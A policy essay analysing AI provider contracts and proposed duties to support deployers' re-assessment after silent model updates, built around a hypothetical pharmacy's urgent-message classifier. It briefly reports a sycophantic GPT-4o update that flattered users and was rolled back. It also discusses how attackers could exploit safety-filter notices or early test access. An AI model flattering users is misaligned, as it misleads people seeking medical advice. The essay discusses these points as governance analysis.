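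The clause would rarely help the pharmacy. Most customers would not see a classifier that blocks 1 urgent message in 500 as a material reduction, and OpenAI does not have to send the email before the update. The pharmacy could run its urgent tests in five business days, but its pharmacists need three weeks to review the errors. If it did leave, the contract would end about 37 days after the email, but the pharmacy needs 77 days to replace a model. Leaving could also be expensive, because a customer that ends a minimum-spend contract early must pay the remainder at once unless it left "for cause". The agreement does not make clear whether an unwelcome update counts as cause.

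OpenAI's warranty may protect deployers more, because it covers whether the service matches its documentation in all material respects. If the documentation states that a dated snapshot stays the same, a deployer could argue that new weights under the old name breach the contract. The deployer would have to prove that the weights had changed, though, and Facchini could not establish why GPT-4.1's answers had shifted over a year. Beta services get much less protection. OpenAI can change them at any time without notice, and under its *Service Terms* it does not promise that they will become generally available.

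Both companies generally limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the pharmacy handled 1,000 messages a day at a little over 1 cent each, it would pay about $4,000 a year and could recover roughly that much at most. This would cover little of the cost of having pharmacists review a new model's errors. The May 2025 text of OpenAI's agreement also requires the customer to cover third parties' claims that relate to the customer's application, and the cap does not apply to that obligation. If a patient sued OpenAI over a missed overdose, OpenAI could try to make the pharmacy pay, as far as the applicable law allowed.

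Cloud hosts may promise longer notice. Under the August 2020 version of Google Cloud's terms, Google had to give 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service, unless it replaced the service with a materially similar one. It also had to give 12 months' notice before significantly changing an API in a way that would break customers' software. ConductAtlas still listed that notice period for such API changes in 2026. But a new model that accepts the same requests does not break the API, however differently it answers them, so the pharmacy might get no such notice of an update that undermines its safety case.

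### Permission to test

A deployer that receives no notice of an update has to rely on its own tests, which its contract may restrict. Abraham and Bucknall count six of nine developers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere does so explicitly in the terms they examined. The other five ban competing uses, which should not stop the pharmacy from testing its own assistant.

Adversarial tests are less clearly allowed. OpenAI's May 2025 terms forbid customers from bypassing its safety measures, so a deployer would be wise to ask OpenAI before testing whether attackers could trick its product.

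Other contracts are stricter. One xAI customer agreement bans using any tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services". Read literally, that covers a program that sends 3,000 test messages and counts the missing code words. The host Together AI also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", according to Abraham and Bucknall. A deployer could breach such a contract by gathering the evidence it needs for its safety case.

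Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for testing done for governance, auditing or academic research. They compare it with existing protections in copyright, financial regulation and whistleblowing. Besides having no commercial intent, a tester might have to be open about its methods and notify the provider within a fixed period.

These conditions suit a university better than a pharmacy chain. If the pharmacy had to publish all 3,000 urgent messages to be open about its methods, a provider could tune its model to pass them. A separate right would fit better, allowing any paying customer to test a service for the safety of their own product and show the results to a regulator. Providers could still limit the volume of requests and forbid customers to train rival models on the answers. Such terms can change, as Google Cloud showed in December 2025 when it clarified its customers'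 rights to run benchmark tests.

### What public buyers get

Governments do not always get better standard terms than a pharmacy chain, even though they buy on a larger scale. OpenAI's agreement for US federal buyers, published by the reseller Carahsoft, contains the same clause on updates, with the same five business days to respond. An agency might negotiate better terms in an individual order.

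Anthropic's terms for US federal buyers show what such a negotiation can achieve. They attach to the order the version of the data-processing addendum in force on the order's start date, which fixes the rules for handling the agency's data. A buyer could ask to fix the model in the same way, with an attachment listing the snapshot, classifier version and numerical precision in use on the day the contract begins. The provider would then need the buyer's agreement to change anything on the list.

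In the EU, public bodies can use voluntary template contract clauses for buying AI, with a fuller version for high-risk systems. The clauses mainly set obligations for the company that supplies the finished system. If a public hospital bought the pharmacy's assistant under these clauses, the pharmacy would take on those obligations and would still need matching promises from its model provider.

### What a duty could require

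A law or contract could oblige the provider to help in at least seven ways.

| Duty | What it restores in the pharmacy's argument | Main cost to the provider | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of changes to listed components | Nothing by itself, but it shows which assumptions will lapse and when | Writing notices and delaying changes that are not urgent | A regulator that can inspect the provider's change records |
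| A period with both versions running | The tested weights or classifier stay in service until re-assessment ends | Capacity for two versions | The deployer, which can call both |
| Safety results before and after the change | Some support for the assumption that errors stay of the same kind | Little, if the provider already runs the tests | A regulator that can compare them with internal results |
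| Early test access | The assistant in service treats messages as the tested one did | A second serving stack before launch | The deployer, which can see whether access came |
| Running deployers' own tests before release | The same, but only for the messages in the test set | Computing, secure storage and staff to deal with failures | The deployer, under its contract |
| A long-term support tier | The weights stay the same for years | Capacity that few customers use | The deployer, under a paid contract |
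| An error instead of automatic routing | Each message reaches the tested model or none | Very little | The deployer, with a single request after the retirement date |

Advance notice and early access work best together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, by Neumann and Singh, explains that the parts of an AI product can interact in ways that nobody could predict by examining each part alone. In one example, an employee makes a passing complaint to a company's mental-health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the complaint ends in a formal report. Even if the outside service's supplier truthfully announced that its new classifier catches more crises, the company would still have to run the whole chain to learn that the product now reports employees who are only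 tired.

Early access would let the pharmacy do this before the update affected any patient. The provider would have to offer the complete new serving stack, not just the new weights.

If the provider ran deployers' tests itself, small companies would need less equipment and could learn about problems before the release date. OpenAI showed with its Evals platform that a provider can host this kind of work, though it decided to close the platform and published a guide to moving to another tool, Promptfoo.

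Running the tests would be affordable. The pharmacy's urgent set costs about $27 to run at the GPT-4.1 prices used earlier, so 10,000 similar sets would cost about $270,000 per update. Handling the results would be harder. If each customer's test set had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless update would trigger about 500 of them. A provider could not block a release over every failure, so its duty would have to be limited to reporting the results to each customer.

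Deployers would also have to give the provider their test messages, which become less useful if the provider trains on them. Anthropic's terms already forbid it from training models on customers' content. OpenAI says it will not use such content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees, so a deployer would need an agreement that allows testing but rules out training.

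Long-term support looks feasible for at least some models, because hosts have kept models running well after their developers retired them. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its API on 20 April 2026. Abraham and Bucknall report that Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Bedrock kept a Cohere model for 338 days after Cohere's retirement date. Both periods are longer than the pharmacy's 77 days. But Cohere and Amazon published no notice explaining the difference in dates, so a deployer could not have planned for the extra time.

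The least burdensome duty on the list is to return an error when a deployer requests a retired model. An error is not the safer choice for every product, so the law should let each deployer decide, as Azure does, and make an error the default.

### Why the provider is the right party to ask

The main argument for requiring providers to support re-assessment is that only the provider knows what it changed. Neumann and Singh point out that each company in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages.

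A provider can also inform every customer with one notice. If 1,000 deployers each spend a day trying to work out why their products behave differently, together they spend more than four years of one person's working time looking for something the provider already knew. Most still won't find the cause. The provider has little reason to consider this lost time because its customers are the ones who lose it.

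Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) support part of this argument in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They study companies that modify someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, and conclude that these companies may be unable to identify and reduce the risks if they lack access to the model or information about it. They also consider it sensible for regulation to start with the original developers, which generally have more resources. Their paper excludes companies that use a model unmodified, but those companies have even less insight into how it works.

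*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* makes the economic argument that businesses would build on AI with more confidence if they had clear expectations of how models would change. It gives the example of a hypothetical health-care start-up that has to withdraw its mental-health assistant because the assistant begins to echo patients' wishes after a routine update. The argument is plausible, but the article doesn't measure how much adoption depends on such expectations.

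The article also cites the faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, that crashed 8.5 million computers. The comparison understates one danger of model updates, because an assistant with a stricter classifier keeps answering, which makes the change harder to notice than a crash. Suppliers want to send security updates out quickly, but releasing this one to a small share of computers first would have limited the damage.

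Abraham and Bucknall note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. They claim only that such rules can coexist with fast-moving technology, not that AI carries identical risks. This answers the objection that a duty to support re-assessment is unworkable in principle. But AI providers change their products far more often than aircraft makers do, so copying the procedures unchanged could be very expensive.

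### Urgent fixes and attackers

A strict notice period could keep a dangerous model in service. OpenAI began correcting a sycophantic GPT-4o update on 27 April 2025, two days after finishing its release. A rule requiring 30 days' notice of every change would have delayed the correction until 27 May, while people kept asking the model for advice about their medication.

An exception for emergencies solves this problem, but the law would still have to set a deadline for the notice. If an emergency fix made the pharmacy's assistant miss every urgent message, the pharmacy could miss about 20 a week until it received the notice.

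| When the notice arrives | Urgent messages missed by then, on average |
|---|---|
| One hour after the fix | 0.1 |
| One day after | 3 |
| Three days after | 9 |
| 30 days after | 86 |

A provider can send an automatic notice when it makes the fix, without delaying the fix. The pharmacy's software could then switch on its plain word search until the urgent tests have finished. A fuller explanation could follow a few days later. This would protect patients better than a long notice period with a vague exception for emergencies, which a provider might come to use for most changes. To discourage that, the provider should have to record why each fix could not wait and show the record to a regulator on request.

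Under its agreement with customers, OpenAI tries to notify a customer before suspending service, but may act without warning where reasonably necessary. It also tries to keep any suspension during a security emergency as narrow as possible. A clause on model changes could follow the same pattern.

Notices could also help attackers. The invented notice about the self-harm filter gave the number of harmful requests the filter blocked before and after the change. An attacker could have learned from it that 9 per cent of such requests were getting through and that the weakness would last until 1 March. The pharmacy needed to know in advance that the new filter would wrongly block 20 urgent messages in 10,000, which is of very little use to an attacker, but it could have waited for the figures on harmful requests. The provider could therefore publish the new filter's error rate on legitimate messages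 ahead of the change and hold back the results on harmful ones until afterwards.

Early test access is riskier, because an attacker could practise attacks on the new classifier before its release. The provider could restrict access to customers whose identity it has checked, and Anthropic's terms already require customers to cooperate with such checks. Some attackers would still get through. For a classifier that guards against the most dangerous requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, a provider would have good reason to refuse early access and give notice only when the change takes effect.

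### Old models and unknown uses

Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity, and a duty to keep old ones running would leave less capacity for new models. The cost to each deployer depends on how many share it. Suppose an old model needs one server that costs $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year. If 100 deployers shared the server, each would pay $1,750 a year, which would add 44 per cent to the pharmacy's bill of $4,000. If only the pharmacy still wanted the model, its bill would rise to about 45 times what it is now.

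Paid support is therefore a reasonable answer for large deployers and for models that many companies still use. OpenAI may already let some developers buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, but it doesn't guarantee this. A small deployer using a model few others use would get little from such an offer. A fixed period in which both versions run would help it more, since a provider can plan for 90 days of overlap and most customers will move before the end. For the pharmacy, 90 days would leave 13 days to spare, which is enough for a minor delay but not for starting again with another model.

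Deployers that rely on long-term support also need protection against early withdrawal. Anthropic's terms let it suspend any part of the service if providing it to the customer would materially increase Anthropic's costs. A deployer that pays for two years of access should make sure that such a clause does not apply. The provider would still need the right to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

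Providers can also object that they don't know what their customers do with a model. Williams and colleagues think original developers are unlikely to be able to predict or reduce the risk from every later modification. That is a good reason not to make providers guarantee that an update is safe for every product, but it is a weaker objection to requiring them to report changes. A provider can announce that it has retuned a classifier without knowing that a pharmacy relies on one code word.

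This objection applies more strongly to before-and-after safety results, because the provider chooses the tests and they may have nothing to do with medicine. The pharmacy could use the results to decide what to examine first, but it would still need its own tests to support Claim A (fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000 missed). If providers had to publish results for every use a customer might have, they would produce many numbers that nobody relied on.

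Lawmakers could limit the duty to high-risk uses, which would save money on early access and parallel running. Customers would then have to register their products so that the provider knew whom to support. However, the pharmacy might fall outside the legal category even though a missed overdose can kill. A provider could also avoid the expense by banning high-risk uses in its terms. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that rules for original developers might lead them to restrict modifications too heavily. Limiting the duty makes little sense for notices, because sending one to every customer costs about as much as sending it to a few.

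### Contracts or regulation?

Leaving the matter to contracts has advantages. Deployers have different needs, and the parties can settle the details without waiting for legislation. Anthropic's terms allow amendments that both sides sign, so a large hospital group could negotiate a list of components and a notice period. Providers also compete on support. A deployer with a slow approval process can already choose OpenAI's six months' notice over Anthropic's 60 days.

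A small deployer can choose between standard contracts but can rarely change one, and it may have no practical way to enforce the terms it accepts. A customer in the European Economic Area must first spend 45 days trying to settle a dispute with Anthropic informally. If that fails, the case goes to a single arbitrator in Dublin, and customers give up the right to join a class action. The pharmacy could claim at most about $4,000, so it would be unlikely to bring a case. A notice clause in its contract would be useful mainly because Anthropic might honour it voluntarily.

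Regulation can change a provider's standard terms for everyone, without each customer having to negotiate. In November 2023, Google Cloud revised five sections of its terms to comply with an Australian law on unfair contracts, and in September 2025 it added terms for the EU's Data Act. A regulator could also demand the provider's change records, which deployers cannot see, and compare them with the notices the provider sent.

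Rules also have drawbacks. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist fixed thresholds because they add compliance work, expose companies to more audits and remove some of the freedom that silent updates allow. Companies would also argue over the definitions. Williams and colleagues add that regulation can burden smaller firms more. That concern applies to small providers, since a company with few servers would find it much harder than Google to run two versions of a model at once.

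These costs are lowest when one action by the provider serves all its customers. A law could reasonably require every provider to notify customers automatically when it changes a listed component, let them choose to receive an error instead of having their requests routed automatically, and allow them to test the service they pay for. These measures don't require much extra capacity or any knowledge of the customer's product. Providers could also give advance notice of non-urgent changes almost as cheaply, though they would have to plan their releases earlier.

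Parallel running and early access cost more, so it would make sense to require them first from large providers and for high-risk uses, as long as providers could not avoid the requirement by banning those uses in their terms. Long-term support and customers' own tests are better left to paid contracts, because their cost grows with each customer's demands.

Lawmakers who are unwilling to set notice periods could instead require each provider to publish, for every model name, what it will keep fixed, how much warning it will give and what happens after retirement. A regulator could then penalise providers that break these promises. A provider could still offer only two weeks' notice, but the pharmacy would know this before building on the model and would not have to go to arbitration in Dublin to enforce it.
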